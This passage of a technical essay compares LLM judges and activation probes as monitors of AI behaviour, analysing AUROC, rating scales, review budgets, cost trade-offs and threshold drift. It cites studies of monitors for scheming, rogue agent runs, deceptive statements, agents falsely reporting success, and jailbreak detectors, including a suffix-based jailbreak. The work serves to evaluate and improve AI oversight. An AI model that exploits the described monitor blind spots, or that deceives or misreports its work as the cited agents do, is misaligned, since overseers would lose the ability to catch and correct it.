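Metz's method doesn't require the raw scores to be normally distributed, because it uses only their order, as the bell-curve model does with a judge's p(YES). In *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, Hanley (1996) checked whether rescaling the scores can make both the healthy and diseased groups roughly normal. Hanley took pairs of distributions with very different shapes, rescaled each pair so that the healthy group became normal, and found that the diseased group usually looked close to normal as well.

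This doesn't solve the problem with the colonography data, because no stretching can separate patients who all scored zero. The fitting method can treat the zeros as one wide category, but it must then rely on an assumption about the curve's shape across most of the plot, and the data can't test that assumption.

Defenders also argue that a pair of error rates can't show which reader is better. *Binormal model* notes that if one reader has the higher TPR and the other the higher TNR, the difference may only reflect their thresholds. By that reasoning, the polyp software simply made radiologists more willing to report polyps. Mallett and colleagues reply that a microscope also changes the point at which someone can detect an abnormal cell, and nobody dismisses that as just a shift in threshold.

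The radiologists could have got part of the same result without the software, by reporting spots they had noticed and dismissed. But they couldn't have reported polyps they had never noticed, so the software probably did more than move a threshold. Similarly, when a new prompt makes an LLM judge flag more transcripts, we need an ROC curve, or at least a comparison at equal FPR, to tell whether the prompt did more than move the judge's threshold.

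The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Halligan and colleagues accept that AUROC is useful early in testing, and recommend net benefit once the clinical setting is known. Metz advised using ratings on borderline cases, where readers have doubts to express. Obvious cases don't produce a spread of ratings.

### Comparing AI with radiologists

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 mammogram readers who had taken part in PERFORMS, Britain's national scheme for checking readers' skill. The study used mammograms of 1,200 breasts, 318 of them with cancer. The readers' mean AUROC was 0.878 and the AI's was 0.942.

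The readers had graded each breast from 1 to 5, and the AI had scored it from 0 to 100. Taib and colleagues calculated both areas by joining the points on each ROC curve with straight lines, which lowers the readers' figure because their scale is coarser. The readers' scale may also have fewer than five useful levels. A 1 means normal and a 2 means benign, and Mallett and colleagues point out, in discussing a similar American scale, that a benign finding is no more suspicious than no finding.

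We can estimate the penalty from the published error rates. The average reader caught 87.5% of cancers and wrongly recalled 20.8% of breasts without cancer, which would give an AUROC of 0.83 for the verdicts alone. If the evidence behind those verdicts follows bell curves of equal width for breasts with and without cancer, the same rates imply an AUROC of about 0.917 for that evidence. At the same FPR, the AI caught 92.1% of cancers, and the same formula gives it 0.942, which matches its measured AUROC. So the gap between the AI and the readers may be closer to 0.025 than to the reported 0.064. This estimate is rough, and averaging over readers with different thresholds probably makes the human figure a little too low.

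The AI still did better than the average reader. The best evidence is a comparison that doesn't use AUROC, in which Taib and colleagues set the AI's threshold to match the average reader. With TPRs matched, the AI wrongly recalled 107 breasts and the average reader 184. With FPRs matched, the AI found 293 cancers and the average reader 278, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The AI's maker, Lunit, funded the study but had no part in producing it.

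Other researchers deal with the coarse human scale by fitting smooth curves to the ratings. *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography*, which compared imaging methods rather than AI, did this for both 5-point and 7-point ratings from the same readers. If the PERFORMS readers had enough false alarms spread across their grades, such a fit would remove most of the penalty. For readers like those in the colonography study, it would remove the penalty only by relying on guesswork.

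In Sweden, *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) plotted the radiologists as a single point against the ROC curves of three AI systems. If the point lies above a curve, the radiologists catch more cancers than that AI system at the same FPR. This comparison doesn't require an area under the curve for the radiologists or matching rating scales.

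Even so, the winner depended on which women counted as having cancer. When Schurz and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the scan, the radiologists caught 93% at a TNR of 93% and beat all three AI systems. With 36 months of follow-up, the radiologists caught 54%, about the same as the AI. The shorter period favours the radiologists because a radiologist had recalled most of the women diagnosed within a year. Developers of monitors can make the same mistake if they label a transcript as bad only when an existing judge flagged it for review. The judge would then look excellent compared with any probe, whatever the metric.

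### From radiologists to LLM judges

The number of rating levels affects AUROC in the same way for any reader, so a handful of well-spread grades should make an LLM judge's AUROC nearly comparable with a probe's. But the judge may not spread its grades well. The colonography readers scored many cases at zero, which lowers AUROC but leaves the strict end of the curve intact, where a developer who wants few false alarms will operate. The cluster of scores at 100 in *Telling FIBS* does more harm because it affects that end.

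Radiology's strongest objection to rating scales is weaker for LLM judges. Dorfman and colleagues called the thresholds on a research scale "virtual operating points" because no clinic recalls patients at a confidence of 37. A developer, however, can run the rating prompt in deployment and flag everything above 37. The objection still applies fully if the deployed judge gives only a one-word verdict, because the AUROC from its ratings then describes a different monitor from the one in use.

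Gur and colleagues' reassuring result is the least safe finding to apply to LLM judges. Radiologists make recall decisions as part of their daily work, and asking them for a score seems not to have changed how they looked at the image. A language model has no comparable routine work, and a small change to the prompt can change its error rates a lot, as it did for the restaurant judges in the previous section.

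Developers can easily repeat the experiment with an LLM judge. They would ask the judge for verdicts in one run and ratings in another, draw the ROC curve from the ratings, and measure how far the point from the verdicts lies from that curve. The colonography study left two months between readings so that the radiologists would forget the cases, but a language model keeps no memory between runs, so developers don't need to wait. The model can also read thousands of transcripts, enough to give narrower intervals than Gur and colleagues had for single readers.

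The same test could show why the scheming judges did so much better with a rating out of ten than with a verdict. If the verdict point lies on the rating curve, the metric explains the whole difference, but if it lies well below the curve, asking for a number made them better judges.

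## How can an LLM judge be made to give a graded score?

A developer can read the probability behind the judge's verdict, ask for the verdict several times and average the answers, ask for a number instead, or average all the numbers the judge might have written, weighted by their probability. The methods differ in the model access they need, their cost, and whether the judge still answers the original question.

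| Method | What the developer needs | Cost compared with one verdict | Possible score levels | Same question as the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(YES) | Token probabilities | The same | Practically unlimited | Yes |
| Average of n verdicts | Text, and a temperature above zero | Up to n times as much | n + 1 | Yes |
| Written rating | Text | About the same | As many as the scale has, fewer in practice | No |
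| Expected rating | Token probabilities | About the same | Practically unlimited | No |

### Reading the probability behind the verdict

Just before the judge writes its verdict, the model has a probability, q, for every token it could write next. Gulati and Wunder add up q over the tokens that spell yes, do the same for no, and calculate

p(YES) = q(yes tokens) / [q(yes tokens) + q(no tokens)]

A judge that puts a probability of 0.60 on yes tokens, 0.20 on no tokens and 0.20 on everything else has a p(YES) of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The developer needs an open model or an interface that returns token probabilities, but doesn't have to run the judge again.

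Matching tokens only by how they begin could distort the score. Under such a rule, 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary count as "no", including "not" and "November". Gulati and Wunder compared this kind of matching with exact matching, and the AUROC differed by at most 0.0011 in any of their six settings.

Commercial interfaces typically return only the 20 most likely tokens. When Gulati and Wunder imposed that limit on their open models, the AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. At most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither verdict word in the top 20, and these were given a neutral score of 0.5. Twenty tokens are therefore enough for judges like these, which put nearly all their probability on the two verdicts.

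The scores also bunch near 0 and 1, with 68% to 96% of them within 0.02 of either end, depending on the setting. Few pairs were exact ties, though, so the scores still carry more information than yes/no verdicts. Gemma's 1,319 scores on GSM8K took 144 different values, and the largest group of identical scores held 64 answers. A wrong answer could therefore tie with at most 63 of the 1,239 correct ones, or about 5%. Since a tie lowers a pair's contribution to AUROC by at most half a point, ties lowered that AUROC by at most 0.026, and the limit is lower in the other five settings.

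Rounding p(YES) to two decimals in the logs would bring the ties back, because 96% of those Gemma scores would then share only six values. Storing the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], avoids this because a probability of 0.999 becomes 6.9 and 0.99999 becomes 11.5.

### Averaging repeated verdicts

A developer who sees only the judge's text output can run the judge several times and use the share of yeses as the score. With n runs, the score can take n + 1 values, because there can be anywhere from 0 to n yeses.

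Suppose the judge returns yes for a bad case with probability 0.4 and for a harmless case with probability 0.1. If the judge runs once on each case, the pair counts for 0.65 on average, as in the earlier example of sampled verdicts.

With five runs each, the bad case gets more yeses 78.6% of the time, the two cases tie 15.8% of the time, and the harmless case gets more 5.6% of the time. The pair's score is now 0.865. Ten runs raise it to 0.945, and it approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. Using p(YES) would have given a score of 1 without repeated runs.

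The developer has to use the average of the runs, not a majority vote. A vote over five runs would give 0.654 for this pair, hardly better than a single run. With many more runs, the result would fall towards 0.5, the same as always choosing the more likely word.

Repeating verdicts helps much less when the judge is confident. If p(YES) is 0.02 for the bad case and 0.001 for the harmless one, the probabilities always rank the pair correctly. With five verdicts on each case, all ten would be no 90% of the time, and the pair would score only 0.546 on average. Even 100 verdicts on each case would raise that to only about 0.91. Gulati and Wunder's judges were mostly this confident, so a handful of repeats would probably have recovered little of the ranking information in p(YES).

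Ten runs can also cost ten times as much as one. One-word verdicts may cost less than that, because most of the computation goes into reading the transcript, and a server can reuse that computation across runs. The saving is smaller for a judge that reasons first, because it has to write its reasoning again each time. Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 runs at temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and got the best results with ten runs at 0.7, although they were measuring calibration, not ranking.

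### Asking for a number

A numerical rating works through any interface. The drawback is that judges tend to use only a small part of the scale.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the scoring scale, keeping the question, answer and grading criteria fixed. It tested thirteen scales, some ordinary (0 to 5, 0 to 100) and some deliberately awkward (0.74 to 1.48). GPT-5-mini was the main judge, and a smaller comparison included sixteen others.

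With every score converted to a common 0–100 range, 14.2% of GPT-5-mini's scores differed by more than 10 points from its score for the same answer on the 0–5 scale. This share averaged 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer and 19.9% on tasks that call for more judgement, such as grading writing. Deciding whether an agent misbehaved is probably closer to grading writing than to checking an answer.

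These shifts don't lower AUROC if the order of the cases stays the same. Kim and colleagues report an AUROC for each judge, from 0.696 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.934 for GPT-5.4, but none for each scale, so we can't tell from their results which scale ranks cases best. They conclude that stronger judges are generally steadier across scales, but there are clear exceptions. Gemma 3 4B separated right answers from wrong ones better than Qwen3 8B did (0.875 against 0.841), yet 88% of its scores moved by more than 10 points between two of the scales, compared with 16% of Qwen's.

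How scores cluster matters more for AUROC. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave exactly 5 to 78.9% of 2,284 answers, although the prompt didn't rule out decimals. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 to 58.5% of them. In the study that tested judges for scheming, models favoured multiples of five on a 100-point scale. Scores clustered on a few numbers in both studies, though Kim and colleagues don't report a preference for multiples of five.

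Some scales with awkward endpoints spread the scores out. On a scale from 0.74 to 8.74, only 25.6% of answers got the most common score. The extra spread would help a monitor if it reflected real differences between cases, but it could also be noise, and Kim and colleagues didn't test which it was.

Their most effective way to make scales agree was to tell the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct answer. On the MATH-500 benchmark with the 6.2–7.2 scale, this cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. It also put 95.4% of the answers on the top score. The same approach is risky for a monitor, because telling the judge when to give 100 encourages the pile-up of maximum scores that stopped two of the judges in *Telling FIBS* from flagging anything at 1% FPR.

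No single scale seems to be best for every judge and dataset. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely ratings from small open models followed human scores on five scales, ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. Across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, each scale was best at least once. Choosing the scale on separate validation data worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10, and a developer with some labelled transcripts could choose a scale this way.

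### Averaging over the ratings a judge might give

Two transcripts can both get a 7 when the judge nearly gave one of them an 8 and the other a 6. The expected rating keeps this difference by weighting each allowed rating s by its probability P(s):

expected rating = sum of s × P(s) / sum of P(s)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 8, the expected rating is 7.4. If it assigns the 0.4 to a rating of 6 instead, the expected rating is 6.6.

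G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text, is the usual starting point for this approach. As Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe it in *TrustJudge*, G-Eval leaves out the division, so any probability on words that aren't ratings drags the score down. With 0.5 on 8, 0.3 on 9 and 0.2 on some opening word, G-Eval's sum is 6.7, while the normalised rating is 8.4. (The formula printed in *TrustJudge* exponentiates the probabilities before normalising them. Taken literally, this would squeeze a 1–100 scale into a band less than two points wide, so dividing by the total is safer.)

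Calculating the expected rating requires the same access to token probabilities as p(YES), but the limit of 20 tokens can matter more because the list has room for nine or ten ratings but not a hundred. Some models also split a number such as 87 into two tokens, so the developer has to look up a second set of probabilities.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on AUROC. Its judges assessed two answers to the same prompt, one of which people had preferred. A judge earned one point for favouring the preferred answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for favouring the other answer. AUROC counts pairs in the same way, but the two cases don't have to share a prompt. Averaging over the judge's probabilities beat taking its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons.

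The table shows their results on RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, for judges that gave each answer a separate rating from 1 to 9 without reasoning first.

| Judge | Accuracy, written rating | Accuracy, expected rating | Pairs tied on the written rating | Expected rating's accuracy on those ties | Gain from breaking ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% | 3.7 points |
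| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% | 6.7 points |

The last column multiplies the share of ties by the difference between the expected rating's score on those ties and the 50 points that half credit would give. For GPT-4o, that is 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points. Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement in both rows, so the expected rating seems to have changed little in pairs that the written rating had already ordered.

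With a finer scale of 99 levels instead of nine, GPT-4o's written ratings tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. The expected rating's accuracy also fell, to 86.7%.

*TrustJudge* instead measures how often a judge's separate ratings of two answers contradict its choice in a side-by-side comparison. For Llama 3.1 70B, this happened in 23.3% of pairs with written five-point ratings, 15.8% with G-Eval's sum, and 14.9% with a normalised expected rating on a finer scale. However, two equal ratings count as a contradiction whenever the judge picks one answer side by side, so breaking ties lowers the contradiction rate almost automatically. The comparison with human-checked reference scores is less impressive, with TrustJudge's score the closer one in 45% to 57% of cases on a five-point scale, depending on the judge.

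Liu and colleagues also found that, in most runs, expected ratings followed human scores better than written ratings did. They then trained a small model to combine six judges. Given only written ratings, it reached an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the human scores. Using expected ratings instead raised this to 0.31, and using both raised it to 0.37. Adding summaries of the probabilities, such as how spread out they were, raised it only to 0.38, so a developer who already has both ratings gains little by keeping more of the distribution.

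### Does reasoning first help or hurt?

Many judges write out their reasoning before they answer, which narrows the probability distribution over ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured each distribution's standard deviation as a share of the scale. On RewardBench, reasoning reduced the average from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. When a model's reasoning leads to a 7, the model puts most of its probability on 7, so the expected rating hardly differs from the written one.

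Reasoning had a mixed effect on accuracy. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's written ratings from 84.0% to 85.1% but lowered the accuracy of its expected ratings from 88.0% to 87.4%. For Llama, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.6% with written ratings and from 79.3% to 72.7% with expected ratings. In 30 of 40 comparisons of expected ratings, the judge did better without reasoning. When judges chose between two answers instead of rating them, reasoning usually helped, especially with the smaller models.

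A narrow distribution isn't harmful in itself. Most of Gulati and Wunder's p(YES) scores were close to 0 or 1, but they still gave AUROCs of up to 0.873 because the tiny differences between them followed the evidence. The more likely problem is that the final probabilities depend on the particular reasoning the judge wrote. Suppose a judge's reasoning leads to a yes in 60% of runs, with a p(YES) of 0.99 in those runs and 0.01 in the rest. The judge would look certain in any single run. Averaging p(YES) over several runs would recover a score of about 0.6, with less noise than averaging the verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test averaging over several runs of reasoning.

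Their finding may not hold for current judges. They asked for only a brief explanation, and their strongest model was GPT-4o. A judge may need to reason to follow a long agent transcript, and the better understanding could easily outweigh a narrower spread. *TrustJudge* includes one model trained to reason, a version of Llama 8B that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Even with expected ratings, it contradicted itself in 49% of pairs, compared with 24% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. But Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning itself.

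### When the graded judge is a different judge

Reading p(YES) doesn't change the prompt or the verdict. It only shows the developer more of what produced the verdict. Asking the judge for its verdict several times doesn't change the question either.

Asking for a rating instead of a yes/no verdict changes the question, so the large gain from ratings in the scheming study can't be attributed to finer resolution alone. Even switching from one numerical scale to another shifted some of GPT-5-mini's assessments by more than 20 points out of 100, which is hard to explain as just a change of units.

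Asking a judge for a rating instead of a verdict can change its judgments as well as make its scores finer. The new judgments may well be better, so a gain in AUROC after a change of prompt is weak evidence that the original judge already ranked cases well. If a developer can get p(YES) from the verdict prompt, comparing its AUROC with the rating's on the same cases would help show whether the gain came from better judgments or finer scores. If the rating does better than p(YES), extra levels can't be the only reason for the gain.

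### When the interface hides token probabilities

Sampling can approximate both scores that need probabilities. The share of yes verdicts estimates p(YES), and the average of repeated ratings estimates the expected rating. Repeated ratings offer more levels for the same number of runs, because five ratings from 1 to 10 can have 46 different averages, while five yes/no verdicts can give only six different shares.

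A few runs may be enough for ratings. GPT-4o's spread of 0.103 is about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9, so the average of five ratings would typically differ from the expected rating by about 0.4 points. Repeating the question gives no extra information if the judge returns the same number every time.

Another option is to ask the judge for a verdict and then a numerical confidence level in the same reply, as some psychologists do with people. A confident yes counts as the most suspicious answer and a confident no as the least. Because the judge still answers the original yes/no question first, the confidence level only ranks cases within the yeses and within the noes.

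Using the judge's confidence as a score helps more if the judge is more confident when it is right. A yes is right when the case is bad and mistaken when the case is harmless, so if the judge is more confident in its right verdicts, ranking the yeses by confidence tends to put the bad cases first. Radharapu and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right verdicts from mistaken ones in seven judges that were choosing the better of two answers, and found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69.

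The midpoint verdict of the judge in the earlier examples has an AUROC of 0.841. If the judge's stated confidence ranked cases within the yes verdicts and within the no verdicts with an AUROC of 0.69, the combined score would reach 0.892. That would recover a little over 60% of the gap between the verdict and the judge's full evidence, which has an AUROC of 0.921. If the confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 within each group, it would add nothing, and at 0.47 it would make the ranking slightly worse than the verdict alone.

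## How do monitors compare at the threshold or review budget that will be used?

Some judges give only yes/no verdicts. A developer can still compare such a judge fairly with a probe by adjusting the probe's threshold, either to match the judge's FPR and compare TPRs, or to match its TPR and compare FPRs.

### Matching one error rate

In the running example, the judge's midpoint verdict catches 84% of bad cases at an FPR of 15.9%. At the same FPR, the weaker probe catches 69%. To catch 84%, the probe would have to flag 31% of harmless cases, about twice as many as the judge. The judge does better in both comparisons, although the probe has the higher AUROC.

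Both versions check whether the judge's point lies above the probe's ROC curve, so they pick the same winner, but they can give different impressions of the size of its lead. At an FPR of 1%, the judge's strict verdict catches 37% of bad cases and the probe catches 20%. To catch 37%, the probe needs an FPR of 3.4%, so reviewers would read more than three times as many false alarms. When bad cases are rare, false alarms take up nearly all of the reviewers' time, so the ratio of false alarms is probably the more useful figure.

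This comparison shows which monitor is better at the judge's own operating point, but nobody may use that point in practice, because its FPR is 15.9% and few teams could review that much of their harmless traffic. If the FPR limit is 1%, the midpoint verdict with random mixing has a much lower true positive rate than the probe. The probe is then the better monitor to deploy, even though it does worse in the matched comparison.

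### AUROC as an average over budgets

Many teams have a review budget instead of an FPR limit. They can check a fixed share of cases, so they take the most suspicious ones and want to know what share of all bad cases that catches (the recall, which is the TPR at that budget). Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC is closely tied to the average recall over every budget from 0 to 100%. If a share x of cases is bad, then

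average recall = x/2 + (1 − x) × AUROC

As the review budget grows, each added case is either bad or harmless. Recall averaged over the points where a harmless case is added equals the area under the ROC curve. Recall averages ½ over the points where a bad case is added, because it rises in equal steps from 0 to 1.

Average recall gives a review budget of 80% as much weight as a budget of 5%. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where 8.1% of answers were wrong, the judge's p(YES) had an average recall of 84% and the probe 83%. But at a budget of 5%, the probe found 40% of the errors and the judge 31%. The probe found more errors than the judge at that budget in all six settings.

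| Model and dataset | Most errors any monitor could find at 5% | Probe | Judge's p(YES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 82.5% | 48.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 61.7% | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 27.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 27.2% | 25.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 18.5% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 10.1% | 10.1% | 8.0% |

The probe's 10.1% in the last row is the best possible result, even though it is low. Llama got nearly half of its MATH answers wrong, so reviewing 5% of the answers can catch only about a tenth of the errors, and nearly every answer the probe picked for review was wrong.

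Results were more mixed at larger budgets. At a 10% budget, the probe led in all six settings, but only four of the leads were clearly larger than chance would explain. On MATH, it stayed ahead at every budget tested. On GSM8K, its lead grew for Llama but shrank for Gemma and Qwen, and at 20% neither of those two leads was distinguishable from zero. The probe's advantage for Qwen on GSM8K was therefore at the top of the ranking, which has little influence on AUROC.

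A gain in recall can also sound larger than its effect on the error rate among unreviewed answers. That rate is x × (1 − recall) / (1 − budget), where x is the error rate among all answers and budget is the fraction reviewed. For Qwen on GSM8K, it is 5.1% with the probe and 5.9% with the judge.

These figures use the judge's p(YES). Qwen's yes/no verdict had an AUROC of 0.582, so its TPR was 0.164 higher than its FPR. With that gap, the verdict could have found at most about 20% of the errors within the same budget, whatever the two rates were.

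That limit assumes random selection among ties. If j reviews remain and the next tied group has G cases, W of them bad, random selection finds j × W/G bad cases on average. Gulati and Wunder apply this rule to every monitor, because otherwise the result would depend on the order of the cases in the file. The rule hardly affects p(YES), where at most two answers were tied at the 5% cutoff, but a verdict puts every case the judge flagged into one tied group.

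### A hundred bad transcripts in a million

Serious misconduct may be far rarer than wrong maths answers. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are bad and the team can review 1,000. The table uses the same bell-curve judge and probe as before.

| What the team has | How it picks 1,000 transcripts | Bad ones found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | At random | 0.1 |
| Judge, midpoint verdict | At random from about 159,000 flagged | 0.5 |
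| Judge, verdict at 1% FPR | At random from about 10,000 flagged | 3.7 |
| Weaker probe | The 1,000 highest scores | 6 |
| Judge, graded score | The 1,000 highest scores | 14 |

Coarse output is therefore a real handicap at small review budgets, not only an artefact of AUROC. The midpoint judge flags 84 of the 100 bad transcripts, but the team has no way to pick them out of the 159,000 transcripts it flags. If the team can get only a verdict from the judge, the weaker probe is the better choice.

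The handicap comes from the gap between the judge's threshold and the budget. If the judge flagged only the 1,000 most suspicious transcripts, its verdict would find the same 14 as the graded score. The team could also use the probe to rank the transcripts that the midpoint verdict flags. This would find about 13 if the two monitors made independent mistakes, but two monitors of the same transcript probably share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

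The fraction of a monitor's alerts that are correct depends on how common rogue runs are, as well as on its error rates. *StepShield* (2026) reports an LLM judge that catches 95.4% of rogue agent runs at an FPR of 5.6%. In its test set, 8.1% of runs are rogue, so about 60% of the judge's alerts are correct. If only one run in ten thousand were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 590 would be correct.

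A judge can do badly at a small budget even when bad cases are fairly common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that reported success after failing a task. When flagging a tenth of all runs, a simple classifier trained on the text of the runs found 72% of these cases. The strongest LLM judge found 13%, and random picks would have found 10%. At a flag rate of 5%, the classifier found 51% and the judge 6%. Either poor judgement or a large group of tied scores could put the judge this close to chance, and we can't tell which from recall alone.

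### High AUROC, few catches

Graded scores don't guarantee good performance at a strict threshold. The clearest case is the probe for false statements that Zhang and colleagues tested in *AgentDecept*, which had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 18.9% of bad cases at an FPR of 1%. It would have caught about 71% if its scores for good and bad cases had followed bell curves of equal width.

Only 37 trajectories (an agent's complete runs at a task) were bad. The probe caught 7 of them at the threshold for a 1% FPR, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. The FPRs also count single harmless turns, while the TPRs count whole trajectories. Trajectories averaged 16 turns, and each turn is another chance of a false alarm, so more than 1% of harmless trajectories may cross the threshold for a 1% FPR.

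The AUROC limits how many harmless trajectories can score above the 1% threshold, assuming it compares whole trajectories. About 81% of the bad trajectories score below that threshold, so a harmless trajectory above it outscores at least 81% of the bad ones. But the bad trajectory scores lower in only 2.1% of all pairs of one bad and one harmless trajectory. So at most 0.021/0.811, or 2.6%, of harmless trajectories can score above the threshold. The low catch rate at strict thresholds is real, though a test with more bad cases could easily change it.

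*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports even sharper jumps for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts. Against a jailbreak called SAA, which adds a suffix to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama 2. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold for the lower FPR.

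The choice of FPR can also change which of two graded monitors is better. On Llama 3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 across twelve kinds of attack, and a linear probe had 0.938. MTK caught 74% of attacks and the probe 68% when thresholds were set for a 5% FPR, but at 1% MTK caught 17% and the probe 42%. A developer who needs very few false alarms would do better with the probe, despite its lower AUROC.

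### What each mistake costs

When neither an FPR limit nor a review budget is fixed, costs can decide the operating point. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost of running a monitor at one point on the ROC plot:

cost per case = x × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − x) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A caught 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B caught 47 with 69. Collot and colleagues prefer A, which has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). But A's 16 extra catches came with 64 extra false alarms, so A is the better choice only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If one response in a thousand were a violation and the judges' error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than about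 360 times as bad.

All points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, whose slope is

(1 − x) × cost of a false alarm / (x × cost of a miss)

To find the monitor with the lowest expected loss, Provost and Fawcett slide a line with this slope in from the upper left corner of the plot until it touches a monitor's point. The points that lines of different slopes can touch first form the convex hull, the tightest outline that bends only outward around all the monitors' points and the lower left and upper right corners. The plot includes every point on a probe's curve but only one point for a yes/no judge. A monitor with no point on the hull is never the single best choice, however the two kinds of error are weighted and however rare the bad cases are.

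The censored-model experiment by Casademunt and colleagues gives a good example. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the judge and the probe had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.832 and 0.827, but they ran at very different points. The judge caught 95.5% of untruthful answers and flagged 29.0% of truthful ones. The probe caught 68.7% and flagged 3.2%. Both points lie on the hull. If 1% of answers were untruthful, the probe would be cheaper when a miss costs between about 5 and 95 false alarms, and the judge when it costs between about 95 and 1,600. (The error bars on both FPRs are wide, so these limits are rough.)

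For Qwen3-32B, the judge caught 80.9% at an FPR of 8.3%, and the probe caught 85.7% at an FPR of 43.0%. A developer who accepted an FPR of 43.0% could do better than the probe by taking all the judge's flags and adding a random share of the other answers, which would catch 88%. The probe's point is therefore inside the ROC convex hull, which rules out the probe at this threshold. Judging it at other thresholds would require its full ROC curve.

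### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that AUROC applies different standards to different monitors. A developer who doesn't yet know the ratio between the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm could work out the cost at the best threshold for each plausible ratio, then average the results, giving more weight to more plausible ratios. How plausible each ratio is depends on the problem, so the weights should be the same for every monitor. AUROC can be rewritten as an average of this kind, but with weights that depend on each monitor's own distribution of scores.

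Read as an average cost, AUROC tests a yes/no verdict only at cost ratios where the verdict is useless. A verdict has two score levels, so all the weight falls on two cost ratios. For the midpoint judge, with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, a false alarm costs 5.3 times as much as a miss at one ratio, and using the verdict costs exactly as much as flagging nothing. At the other, a miss costs 5.3 times as much as a false alarm, and using the verdict costs exactly as much as flagging everything. The ratios in between, where using the verdict costs less than either alternative, get no weight. A probe's scores, by contrast, spread the weight over many ratios.

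Hand proposes another summary, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every monitor. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem arises only if we assume users always find the best threshold. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and treat all cost ratios on a 0-to-1 scale as equally likely. Expected cost then falls linearly as AUROC rises, with the same weights for every monitor. They add that Hand's criticism doesn't apply to AUROC as a measure of ranking.

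I find this reply mathematically convincing but not much help in choosing a monitor. Users do miss the best threshold, but a threshold set at the score of a randomly chosen case would flag more than half of all traffic half the time.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that AUROC is coherent when a team can examine only a fixed share of cases. In that setting, AUROC averages over every possible share as if all were equally likely, which they consider "seldom if ever appropriate". Gulati and Wunder's identity uses the same averaging. A team that knows its budget can compare recall at that budget without settling the dispute over AUROC.

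### Thresholds that drift

A threshold keeps its FPR only while harmless traffic resembles the data used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave a lower FPR, so the small size of the Dolly calibration set (200 prompts) doesn't explain the increase.

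Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the FPR back to around 5%, but MTK's average TPR on Llama 2 fell from 97% to 57%. Much of the earlier TPR had come from a threshold that allowed more false alarms. Two monitors with a nominal FPR of 5% may therefore have quite different actual FPRs, and comparing their TPRs would favour the one with the higher actual FPR.

Casademunt and colleagues' probe drifted more. Its threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, but it produced a 43% FPR on Qwen3-32B.

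*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares an agent's text with known examples. Its threshold gave no false alerts on 192 harmless replies during calibration, but with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. For the first model, the stricter threshold had also reduced the number of problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

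A monitor can still work when its scores drift. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects hidden triggers in prompts from how often a large model accepts words that a smaller model drafts for it. The normal acceptance rate ranges from about 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for maths problems, so one threshold can't suit both. But acceptance rates for triggered prompts fall far below the normal range in all four domains tested, so a new threshold set on traffic like that in deployment is enough to correct for the drift.

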